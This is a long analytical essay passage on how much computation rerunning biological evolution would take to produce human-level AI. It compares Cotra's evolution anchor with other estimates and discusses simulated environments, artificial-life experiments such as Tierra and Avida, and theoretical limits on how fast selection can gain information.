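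This is a reconstruction from the results. Other inputs might produce the same digits, though it would be quite a coincidence for both figures to match to three digits. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. Their idea is still good, but it doesn't give a tighter bound than Cotra's until someone also works out how little of the sunlight's energy reaches a nervous system.

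The energy stored by photosynthesis sets a rough limit on how much computation nervous systems could have done. Photosynthesis stores about a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and almost all animals live on that energy. If nervous systems had used all of it for a billion years, at the human brain's efficiency, they would have performed about 2 × 10^44 FLOP. But animals get only part of the energy, and their nervous systems use only part of that. If nervous systems used 1% of the stored energy, the total would be 2 × 10^42 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the nervous systems of Cotra's worms would need about 0.2%. Her total is therefore within the limit, and it could be too low by a factor of several hundred at most, unless small animals' nervous systems do more computation per joule than human brains or a synapse's activity is equivalent to much more arithmetic than she assumed.

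### The totals side by side

The last column compares each total with Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 12 to 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | 15 to 25 |
| Erdil | 10^45 | 18 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds, as published | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 | 14 |
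| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds, with years converted to seconds | 5 × 10^47 and 2 × 10^48 | 21 to 22 |

Even the smallest entry is hundreds of billions of times the compute used to train Grok 4. A newer model trained with two or three times as much compute would change the last column by less than one order of magnitude.

### What the totals count

The rows of the table don't all measure the same thing. Cotra tried to estimate the computation that nervous systems performed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation a computer would need to simulate them, which can be much more.

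At the top of their range, simulating a neuron takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, so simulating a human brain, with nearly 10^11 neurons, would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. A 20-watt brain could do no more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, even if it ran at Landauer's limit and each operation took only 100 erasures. The rest of the estimate comes from representing chemistry and electricity as numbers. Ahuja and Schmidt note more generally that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did. Engineers need this extra computation only if intelligence depends on the fine detail of a neuron, rather than just the job the neuron does. Today's neural networks have become very capable while leaving out nearly all of that detail, which is a good reason to give the top of the range little weight.

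A second problem is that neural activity isn't selection. Natural selection acts on whole lives, and each life yields roughly one result, the number of offspring. The neurons' work during that life is the computation needed to produce that result. Shulman and Bostrom count it because scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and scoring intelligence would plausibly require running the candidate's brain.

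The same amount of computation can therefore correspond to very different amounts of search. If a nematode lives for ten days, its nervous system performs about 10^10 FLOP in its lifetime. Cotra's total would cover 10^31 such lives, but only 10^17 human lives of 30 years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed, so 10^31 worms is at least a plausible number. But those lives would all be trials of worms, so we can't infer from the total how many attempts it took to get from an ape to a person.

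Hardly any of those trials tested intelligence. Nematodes have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and *C. elegans* still has only 302 neurons. Selection acted on nematodes throughout that time, but mostly on traits such as resistance to parasites and the ability to survive drought. Shulman and Bostrom note that even in animals with larger brains, much of selection goes toward contests like the one between parasites and immune systems.

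Cotra calls the nematode the "average ancestor", which slightly obscures the fact that nearly all the worms in her sum belong to lineages that never led to people. The evolution of apes into humans used far less computation. Suppose that 10 million of our ancestors were alive at any given time since the split from chimpanzees, which is generous, and that each had a brain as powerful as ours. Over 6 million years they would have performed 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or 0.002% of Cotra's total.

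That smaller number should not be used as the bound. The last 6 million years of evolution started from an ape's brain, which engineers don't have, and no one running a blind search can tell in advance which lineages will succeed. Anyone repeating the search without knowing where to look therefore needs enough computation to cover the worms as well. The two numbers differ by nearly five orders of magnitude, so the estimate depends heavily on which stage of evolution one thinks was hard.

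A FLOP total doesn't measure how capable the result should be, since the same number of operations can evidently achieve far more in one kind of search than in another. Ahuja and Schmidt give Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's worms perform that many operations in about two seconds, and would match Grok 4's training in 50 seconds. If capability depended only on the amount of computation, both models would be about as capable as whatever evolution had produced within a minute of the first neuron, but they can write essays and computer programs.

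All the estimates that count neurons leave out everything else, including the environment the animals lived in, the first 3 billion years or so of life, and every later organism without a nervous system. A rerun of evolution might have to simulate the environment too, which would take more computation. Cotra acknowledged that for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

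Bacteria and similar single-celled organisms show how large the omission could be. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 5 × 10^30 are alive today. A bacterium does a simple kind of computation when it senses chemicals and changes direction in response. If each cell performed just one operation per second, and their number had always been about the same, they would have performed more than 5 × 10^47 FLOP over 3.5 billion years, millions of times Cotra's total.

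There is a fair argument for ignoring organisms without nervous systems. Much of early evolution may have gone into problems such as supplying a cell with energy, which engineers don't need to solve again because they can plug a computer into the mains. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that only the evolution of nervous systems matters for AI. Baum disagreed, because he thought some of the useful work came earlier, in the way the genome itself is organised, which may have made later improvements easier to find. If he is right, 10^41 FLOP is enough to rerun evolution only for someone who already has a genome as good as the one the first animals inherited.

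## Whether a rerun must also simulate bodies and surroundings

A nematode's neurons fire in response to events such as the worm bumping into a grain of soil or smelling bacteria. A computer rerunning evolution's search would have to simulate those events too, but Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the neurons. In nature, nobody had to calculate these events, because soil, water and the bodies of worms follow the laws of physics on their own.

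Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that the total is too low for this reason. He gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose training required a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Keeping track of a board takes almost no computation, but keeping track of a planet might take more than running all the brains on it. Sempere didn't know how big the omission was, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, suggested that an extra 10% would be lost in the estimate's own uncertainty, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

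Jennifer Lin had raised the same problem a few months earlier in a longer critique of Cotra's work, which she later shared as *a review of the bio anchors report*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, she listed three things that a rerun needs besides neurons:

- an environment that mimics the Earth over the course of evolution
- a space of possible brain designs like the one evolution searched
- a way to couple each brain to the environment, which means simulating at least the relevant parts of a body, such as its senses and limbs

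Lin didn't expect engineers to have trouble building the simulated environment, given how good virtual reality already was. But she thought running it could take a significant share of the total computation, and she didn't say how large a share.

### One world or many

Sempere's example of a cheap world is the computer game Minecraft, which has a blocky landscape, weather and animals. The hardware its makers recommend peaks at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. If all the creatures in Cotra's estimate shared one such world for her 10^16 seconds, the extra cost would be:

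5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is ten times Grok 4's training compute, but only one part in 20 trillion of 10^41. Now suppose that each of her 10^21 worms has a Minecraft world to itself:

5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

This is 50 million times Cotra's total. Both calculations use the same game, so the size of the objection depends almost entirely on how many creatures can share one simulation.

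The low estimate is too low because 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s is enough for only one player's surroundings. A Minecraft map covers several times the area of the Earth, but the game calculates only the parts near a player. The high estimate is too high because more than 90% of that computing power is in the graphics card, which draws the picture on the screen, and *C. elegans* has no eyes. Worms that each lived in a private world would also have no competitors.

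A more useful question is how detailed the shared world could be before it took as much computation as the neurons. Simulating the neurons of all Cotra's worms takes 10^25 FLOP/s. The same amount again, which would only double the total, could run one Minecraft-grade simulation for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Each patch would hold about 50 million worms, leaving 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. A computer could then use a thousand operations, ten times a second, to update where the worm's body had moved and what its few dozen sensory neurons could detect there, which might be enough for a worm.

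Giving each animal its own simulated world would greatly increase the computation needed only for animals with tiny brains. A Minecraft world takes 50 million times as much computation as a worm's nervous system, but it would add only 0.05% to the computation needed to simulate a person, using Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. In the later stages of a rerun, then, simulating brains would take far more computation than simulating their surroundings.

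Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated the computation needed for a more scientific simulation of the environment. Running the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that modelled the global atmosphere, for as long as evolution took would require 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They pointed out that this estimate was too high, because a simulation can run faster than real time, and this one simulated a day in 25 minutes. With that correction, simulating 10^16 seconds of weather takes about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly less than their estimate for Minecraft. The model divided the atmosphere into squares about 10 kilometres across, which is too coarse to represent the surroundings of an animal as small as a worm.

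| What the computer simulates besides neurons | Extra FLOP | Compared with Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather, in 10-kilometre squares | 4 × 10^27 | negligible |
| One Minecraft-grade world | 5 × 10^27 | negligible |
| One such world for every 25 square metres | 10^41 | equal |
| One such world for every worm | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times as much |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 | 10^19 times as much |

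### Every atom

The last row comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra counts neurons because of a misleading comparison with learning. When a child learns, activity in the brain is what changes the brain, so it makes sense to count it. In evolution, what changes is DNA, and which DNA survives depends on an animal's heart and gut, and on the weather, as well as on its neurons. On this view, a true upper bound has to cover everything down to the molecules:

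10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the surroundings × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives the answer as 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, which is the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use.

The argument about what to count is good, but the number is nearly worthless. It is based on one operation per atom per second. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so they need more than 10^15 operations per atom for each simulated second. The factor of 10^6 is a guess, and the resulting 10^44 atoms are fewer than there are in the air, let alone the oceans. Those errors make the figure too low. On the other hand, hardly any of the atoms in a person, or in a cubic metre of seawater, affected how intelligence evolved. Meandering Moose doesn't expect engineers to run into this limit, and concludes only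 that we should be less certain about when advanced AI will arrive.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that complete physical accuracy would make a rerun utterly infeasible. They also consider giving the simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, where physics would not have to be simulated. But robots can't live faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years to repeat. Someone would also have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

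### The space of brain designs

The one reason to consider simulating molecules is that a genome contains no wiring diagram. It specifies proteins and when to make them, and physics determines how the proteins fold, which cells stick together and where the nerve fibres grow. This bears on Lin's requirement about brain designs, because a programmer who wants to search the same designs that evolution searched would have to simulate all of these processes, which moves the rerun back towards the last row of the table. The alternative is to invent a simpler code for describing brains and hope that it can describe at least one good brain.

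Nobody knows how to check in advance whether a search for intelligence has its target within reach. The programmer who wrote the five-line search for a string of 100 ones knew the target, and so could be certain that the program could reach it. With intelligence, a code that is too narrow may leave out every design that works, and one that is too broad may make the search hopelessly long. Lin suspected that evolution's space was much larger than the space of AI algorithms in 2020, because the brain's network has a more complicated layout, in which signals run backwards as well as forwards, and its structure changes during an animal's life. She suggested defining a space that includes the brain and then calculating how much computation it would take to search, with a brute-force search as the upper limit. The suggestion is sensible, but she also thought nobody yet knew how to define the space.

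Programmers aren't limited to a fixed network. Stanley (2019) describes neuroevolution, which uses evolutionary algorithms to produce neural networks. It can vary the number of layers and neurons, the connections between layers, the learning rate and the mathematical function inside each neuron. But being able to vary more features doesn't guarantee that any combination of them would produce general intelligence.

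One commenter on Lin's post tried to express the disagreement as the probability that the brain relies on some special design that an imitation of evolution would miss, even with 10^44 FLOP. By the commenter's account, Lin put this at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin agreed with that description and added that people who think a special design matters a lot may be basically unmoved by Cotra's calculation. She is right, because an estimate of the compute needed for a search is useful only if there is something for the search to find. The success of transformer networks since then supports the commenter's view, since they are much simpler than a brain and have become very capable. However, people designed the transformer, so its success is weak evidence about what a blind search would find.

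### Cheaper worlds

Shulman and Bostrom's main reply to the objection about computing requirements is that copying nature would be a poor way to evolve intelligence anyway. AI programs already worked in very abstract environments, such as theorem-proving and simple games. Engineers could design an environment that selected for abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas natural selection often favored quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. Such an environment might take less computation to simulate than a realistic one and select for intelligence more effectively.

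Another reply is that the simulation could leave out whatever its inhabitants can't detect. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that a convincing simulation of human history wouldn't need to model the inside of the Earth in detail, and could fill in the microscopic world only when someone looked through a microscope. Human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits a second, and supplying that would take far less computation than simulating a brain, so most of the computation would go to the brains.

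Bostrom was writing about simulated people who mustn't notice anything odd, whereas a rerun of evolution is meant to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt considered a similar limit, simulating only the detail that our ancestors' sharpest senses could detect, but they noted that microorganisms influenced the evolution of intelligence although no animal could see them. A worm can die of an infection that it never senses, and its death still affects which genes survive. But an engineer who wants intelligence doesn't need an immune system, and could replace the infection with a small random chance of death. The objection is serious only if parasites also indirectly pushed evolution towards intelligence, which is possible but hard to show.

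Simplified worlds also have a practical weakness, because evolution exploits their flaws. Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together in 1994, noticed that if a bug in the simulated physics provided free energy, the creatures would end up using it. The roboticist Alan Winfield writes in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* that robots that do well in simulation often do badly when built, especially if their designs have evolved. In his experience, each extra 1% of accuracy in a simulator takes much more than 1% extra resources. A flaw in the physics may not matter if we only want a mind that can reason, but it would matter if success in the simulated world depended on it.

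Winfield doubts that we could supply enough energy to evolve human-level AI. He estimates that it would take about 200 years of the world's energy use, based on 10^17 joules to simulate and test each human-level candidate and a factor of a million to cover generations, populations, species and failed runs. Both inputs look wrong. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, an H100 chip could run a brain through a 30-year life for about 2 × 10^12 joules, tens of thousands of times less than he assumed. But a million is far too few lives. If 10 million of our ancestors were alive at any time, there have been about 2 × 10^12 of them since the split from chimpanzees. With both corrections, the energy needed is about 40 times higher than his estimate, even without simulating any animals from before that split.

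Any simpler world would take fewer FLOP to simulate, but someone would have to show that it could still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could, and gave up. They came to think that the exercise defeated the purpose of the evolutionary estimate. Evolution's total is appealing because the search really happened, in a world that was good enough. Once an engineer substitutes a simpler world, the estimate no longer describes a process known to have worked.

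### Tierra and Avida

People have been running evolution in simple simulated worlds since about 1990, so there is some evidence on whether a rerun needs more than that. In Tierra, written by the biologist Thomas Ray, the organisms are short programs in a computer's memory. They only have to copy themselves, and, as in nature, nobody writes a fitness function. Ray wrote the first program by hand, using 80 instructions. Random errors supply the variation, and when the memory fills up, a routine Ray named the reaper deletes programs, generally starting with the oldest.

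Parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and some then evolved ways of hijacking the parasites. One program could copy itself without help using only 22 instructions. Ray hadn't planned any of this. But nearly all of these changes helped programs copy themselves faster in a cramped memory, and the programs mostly got shorter. He later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping for something like the Cambrian explosion, the period when most major groups of animals first appear in the fossil record, but nothing like it happened.

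Researchers at the California Institute of Technology developed Avida from Tierra. Programs in Avida still have to copy themselves, but they get extra processing time if they also perform certain calculations on numbers they read in. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves.

The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of ones and zeros and outputs a one wherever they match. Avida's programs have only one logic instruction, NAND, and a program must combine at least five NANDs to perform EQU. Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The easiest doubled a program's processing speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The team started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor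 that could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic functions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. The second set produced more genomes, an average of about 21 million per population compared with 12 million in the first, because its programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

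EQU could still evolve when some of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was essential. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, 111 steps separated the ancestor from the first program to perform EQU, and 18 of those steps were harmful when they occurred.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration of why partial credit matters. It doesn't show that EQU can't evolve without partial credit, because even with no successes in 50 attempts, the true chance could still be as high as about 6% per population. The experiment also doesn't show that partial credit was available on the way from worms to people, because Lenski and colleagues built it into the experiment.

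The experiment supports Shulman and Bostrom, because an extremely abstract world, with no bodies and hardly any physics, produced a complicated ability on ordinary computers. But the ability evolved only when the experimenters rewarded intermediate steps, which they could choose because they knew how logic functions build on one another. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for general intelligence. An abstract world may save a great deal of computation and still leave engineers who want to evolve intelligence with the harder job of deciding what to reward.

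### Why artificial worlds run out of novelty

Once an Avida population can perform all nine functions, it has little left to evolve except faster ways of performing them. Most artificial worlds similarly produce a burst of inventions and then only small refinements. Researchers call a process open-ended evolution if it keeps producing new and more complex things indefinitely. Evolution on Earth seems to be open-ended, but nobody has convincingly built an artificial system that is.

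The most likely reason is that these worlds offer a fixed set of opportunities. In nature, organisms create opportunities for each other, as trees did for climbing animals and flowers did for the insects that feed on them. Tierra had a little of this, since parasites could exist only once there were hosts, but its programs could do very few things to one another. Real matter also has uses that nobody designed. Feathers that keep an animal warm can later help its descendants fly, whereas a digital organism can only use what its world's rules allow. More complex programs are also longer and take more time to copy, so they disappear unless the added complexity quickly brings some benefit.

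The worlds may also just be too small. A population of 3,600 programs is tiny compared with 10^21 worms. If size is the whole problem, more computing power will solve it. But it would be unwise to rely on that, because computers have become far more powerful since 1990, and longer runs of the same worlds have mostly produced similar results.

Some researchers have therefore tried to make the environment change along with its inhabitants. In 2019 a team at Uber built POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers while training the walkers to cross them. Some walkers learned to cross hard courses only because they had first practised on other courses POET had generated, and training walkers directly on those hard courses failed. But POET could vary only a few features, such as gaps and stumps, so it too could run out of new challenges.

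Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses large AI models to supply the missing variety or to recognise it. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used models trained on images and text to identify simulated worlds that kept producing something new. They found simple grid-based worlds that were open-ended by this measure. However, a world can keep scoring as new on this measure without anything in it becoming more capable.

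In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that write software. A language model proposes changes to a program's own code, and the system keeps an archive of old versions, including mediocre ones, in case they lead to better ones later. Over 80 rounds, the score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse without the archive, which fits the finding from Avida that harmful steps can lead to later improvements. But the language model itself stayed the same throughout, so the search was improving how the program used the model's abilities.

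*Digital Red Queen* (2026), also by Kumar and colleagues, uses Core War, the game that helped inspire Tierra, in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. A language model wrote a series of programs, each of which had to beat all the earlier ones. The programs got better against human-written opponents they had never faced. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more and more alike, which is unexpected if the aim is endless variety.

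These systems, like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use models trained on an enormous amount of human work to generate or judge candidates. That may well be the best way to build them, but it means they start with much of what evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. We therefore can't infer from their success whether a blind search in a world that takes little compute to simulate would ever get that far.

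## How much of evolution's search engineers can skip

Simulating the environment with less computation doesn't shorten the search itself. To evolve human-level AI with the compute used to train Grok 4, engineers would have to cut the number of operations in Cotra's total by a factor of 200 trillion. But natural selection was a very wasteful way to look for intelligence, and engineers don't have to repeat that waste.

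### Where the waste was

Shulman and Bostrom name several inefficiencies they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily. The biggest is probably that selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, such as needing more food and a longer childhood. Dangerous surroundings reduce the benefits, because an animal that will probably be eaten within a month has little time to use what it learns.

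Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. Engineers can get past it by keeping some worse candidates for a while, or by setting tests that gradually get harder, as the Avida experimenters did. Natural populations also keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and natural selection does not use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A breeder who noticed that changes to one group of genes nearly always killed the animal would stop trying them.

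These inefficiencies differ greatly in size. Lethal mutations probably account for little of Cotra's total, because an embryo that dies before it has a nervous system adds nothing to a count of neural activity. Weak selection accounts for far more. By a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of not dying out by accident. If it lasts, it takes about 3,000 generations to spread through 10 million animals. An engineer with a reliable test can keep the improvement the first time it appears and copy it into every candidate at once. That cuts the number of mutations needed by a factor of about 50 and the number of generations by a factor of thousands.

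An engineer can also choose the mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), digital organisms evolved rates that were too low for long-term adaptation whenever the fitness landscape had many local optima. Most mutations are immediately harmful, so selection favors a low rate in the short run, even though the population needs mutations to improve. Programmers have also had difficulty setting the rate. Letting it evolve worked on toy problems but usually produced poor values on complex ones.

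Shulman and Bostrom didn't estimate the total savings. They wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knew, and that a rerun of evolution might need as many as 30. The table applies savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude to Cotra's total and to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, recalculated from their inputs.

| Saving (orders of magnitude) | Left of 10^41 FLOP | Left of 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
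|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

The two figures in the last row are slightly less than Grok 4's training compute and an amount that a home computer from 2000 could have performed in about four months. The lower figure is surely too low. In the first row, the search is far out of reach on either total. We can't choose between these rows by listing evolution's inefficiencies, so the case for large savings has to come from theory or experiments.

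### How much selection can learn in a generation

One theoretical approach treats selection as a source of information, measured in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom all but two must die or fail to reproduce for the population to stay the same size. Cutting 16 to 2 means halving three times, so selection supplies at most three bits. Yudkowsky treated this as a speed limit on evolution, but he later added that a simulation with sexual reproduction had not matched it.

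The physicist David MacKay had already explained why sex makes a difference, in a 1999 paper and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* ones and zeros, and fitness is the number of ones, as in the five-line program. Each generation produces twice as many children as can survive, and the fitter half become parents. Fitness rises by at most about one bit per generation without sex, but can rise by about √*G* bits with it.

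Suppose the genome has 10,000 digits, each set at random to 0 or 1 in the starting population. The number of 1s then varies from one individual to the next by about 50 either way. The fitter half average about 40 more 1s than the whole population, so selection makes rapid gains at first. Without sex, selection soon uses up these differences, and only new mutations replace them. Sex shuffles two parents' genomes, which creates new differences every generation, so the rapid gains can continue until most of the digits are 1s.

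The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits, so √*G* is about 77,000. If each generation lasted 25 years, there have been about 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 30 kilobytes to our ancestors' genomes in that time. At MacKay's rate for sexual populations, it could have rewritten the whole genome about three times.

MacKay's higher rate depends on each digit adding to fitness independently of the others. Real genes interact, so a version that helps one animal may harm another, and sex can break up good combinations when it shuffles genes. His figure shows what sex could achieve under ideal conditions, and the true rate for brains might be much lower.

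Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require genes to act separately:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *C* measures how much individuals differ in fitness. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Information here means how much selection changes the likely outcome. If selection fixes ten DNA letters that would otherwise be random, it adds 20 bits.

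In a population of 10,000 sexually reproducing animals with a fairly small variance of 0.01 in relative fitness, selection can gain at most about 140 bits per generation. Earlier researchers found much lower limits because they assumed strong selection, which is inefficient. In the simplest case that Hledík and colleagues studied, very weak selection gains up to *N* bits per unit of *C*, while the strongest possible selection gains one bit.

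The formula also limits what an engineer could learn by copying evolution. If the better half of the candidates reproduce, *C* is 1, so a sexual population gains at most two bits for each candidate it tests. At that rate, filling a human-sized genome would take at least 3 billion tests. If each test ran a human brain for 30 years, at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the search would need about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That is about one 30-millionth of her total, but 6 million times Grok 4's training compute.

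An engineer might do better than this by using shorter tests or by describing the brain in fewer bits, since most of the genome has little to do with the brain. But a real search could need vastly more tests than the minimum. Without partial credit, the five-line program would need about 2^100 tests to learn 100 bits. The minimum assumes that every test is as informative as possible, and nobody knows how close evolution came to that.

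### What a gradient adds

For about three times the computation of running a network once, gradient descent learns a slope for every parameter, and a small example shows how much that can save. Take a network with *N* parameters, *x*₁ to *x*_N, and the simplest possible loss:

loss = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*_N²

The best setting is zero for every parameter, but the program isn't given this information. The slope for each parameter is twice its current value. With a step size of 0.25, one gradient step therefore halves every parameter, which halves the distance to the best setting.

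If we replace the gradient with random mutation and keep each change that lowers the loss, an average trial in this example reduces the remaining distance by a fraction of only about 0.2/*N*, even with the best mutation size. Halving the distance takes about 3.4 × *N* trials. With 100 parameters, that is 340 trials instead of one gradient step, and with a million parameters it is 3.4 million. The gradient therefore saves roughly a factor of *N*, or 12 orders of magnitude for a trillion parameters.

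The example assumes that the loss is smooth, so that the slopes at the starting point are still roughly right where the step ends. If the slopes change by at most *β* for each unit of distance, any step size below 2/*β* will lower the loss, unless the slopes are already zero. In the example *β* is 2, so any step size below 1 works. An all-or-nothing score has no slope to follow, and neither does DNA, because there is nothing halfway between one letter and another.

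This example does not justify subtracting 12 orders of magnitude from Cotra's total. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games by making many random changes to the parameters and averaging the results, without computing gradients through the network. Their method matched a well-known gradient-based method on most of the games. It needed three to ten times as much data, but less computation for each step.

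The gap was so small partly because both methods learned from the game's score. According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, evolution and reinforcement learning, which is learning by reward, both have to get everything they learn about the environment through a single number. A gradient has a much larger advantage when the training data include detailed answers, as text does. Even if a language model learned only a tenth of a bit from each token, the 780 billion tokens that Google used for PaLM would have supplied more than ten times as much information as the human genome can hold.

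Marius Hobbhahn relied on both kinds of saving in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that human knowledge lets engineers "skip" large parts of evolution, so he cut the probability that the evolution anchor is the right guide to training compute from Cotra's 10% to 3%. Lowering it seems reasonable, but he didn't calculate the size of the saving, and the examples suggest that it depends heavily on what feedback the engineers have.

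### Peaks that take too long to reach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities a search like evolution could find. His paper *Evolvability* (2009) assumes an ideal response to every situation an organism might meet, and fitness measures how often the organism gives that response. Mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection acts only on estimates of their fitness. Valiant calls a class of responses evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal in polynomial time.

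A method runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ operations takes a million, while an exponential-time method that needs 2^*n* takes about 10^30. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time.

Valiant proved that some simple rules are evolvable, such as switching on a gene only when certain chemicals are all present, provided each chemical is present half the time, independently of the others. He also showed that everything evolvable is learnable by a computer from examples, but that some learnable things are not evolvable. For example, suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of switches in some secret group are up. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 possible groups. A guess that is wrong by a single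 switch predicts the light correctly half the time, no better than a completely wrong guess, so selection cannot favor guesses that are closer to the right group. An engineer can find the group by recording a little over 100 examples and solving them as a set of equations, which takes about a million operations.

The switch problem is a clear example of a search that an engineer can skip but natural selection can't. Producing human intelligence can't be much like this problem, though, because evolution did produce it. Ordinary gradient descent also fails on the switches when the group is large, because the gradients contain almost no information about which switches belong to the group.

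Rewarding partial progress may not be enough either. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied the NK model, in which an organism has *N* genes and the effect of each depends on *K* others. He proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which the length of every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with *N*. Each step on such a path improves fitness, but if the length doubled with each added gene, a path for 50 genes would have about 10^15 steps. At one step a year, a population would need far longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

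A population on such a path is never stuck, so giving it ways to escape local optima doesn't help. Kaznatcheev also showed that no other kind of evolutionary process could quickly reach a peak on every landscape with *K* = 2, assuming a widely held conjecture in computer science is true. An engineer's search algorithm has the same limit. According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), Kaznatcheev later found that the problem can occur on landscapes with only one peak, if the population always takes the steepest step.

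These results are about the worst landscapes, and real ones may be easier. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019), which Kaznatcheev co-wrote, shows that evolution always reaches a peak in few steps if the network of certain gene interactions is a tree, with no loops. The 2026 review calls the question underexplored. Human-level intelligence also needn't be a peak. If our brains are only part of the way up a very long slope, engineers have to reach that height, not the top.

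Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied how long a population takes to find a sequence with a new function. They found that on many fitness landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours changes towards the target across a broad range of sequences. The time grows only polynomially if the genome keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence that is a few changes from the target, as gene duplication can do. Most copies mutate away from the target and fail, but each new copy starts close to it. Engineers can do the same by saving a promising candidate and restarting from it, but they have to recognise which candidates are promising.

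### From random edits to informed ones

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, is a good early test of how much engineers can shorten the search while keeping the mutations blind. It evolved small machine learning programs out of basic mathematical operations, starting from programs with no instructions. In tests on simple image recognition, evolution rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several tricks that researchers already used. Even for an elementary task, the team found that acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10^12.

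The team sped up the search fourfold by recognising programs that did the same thing as earlier ones, and about another fivefold by stopping weak candidates early. The combined gain, slightly more than one order of magnitude, is tiny compared with the savings needed to rerun evolution. Other savings were possible, but the team measured these. The team also chose the operations and the tasks, and designed each program with separate parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

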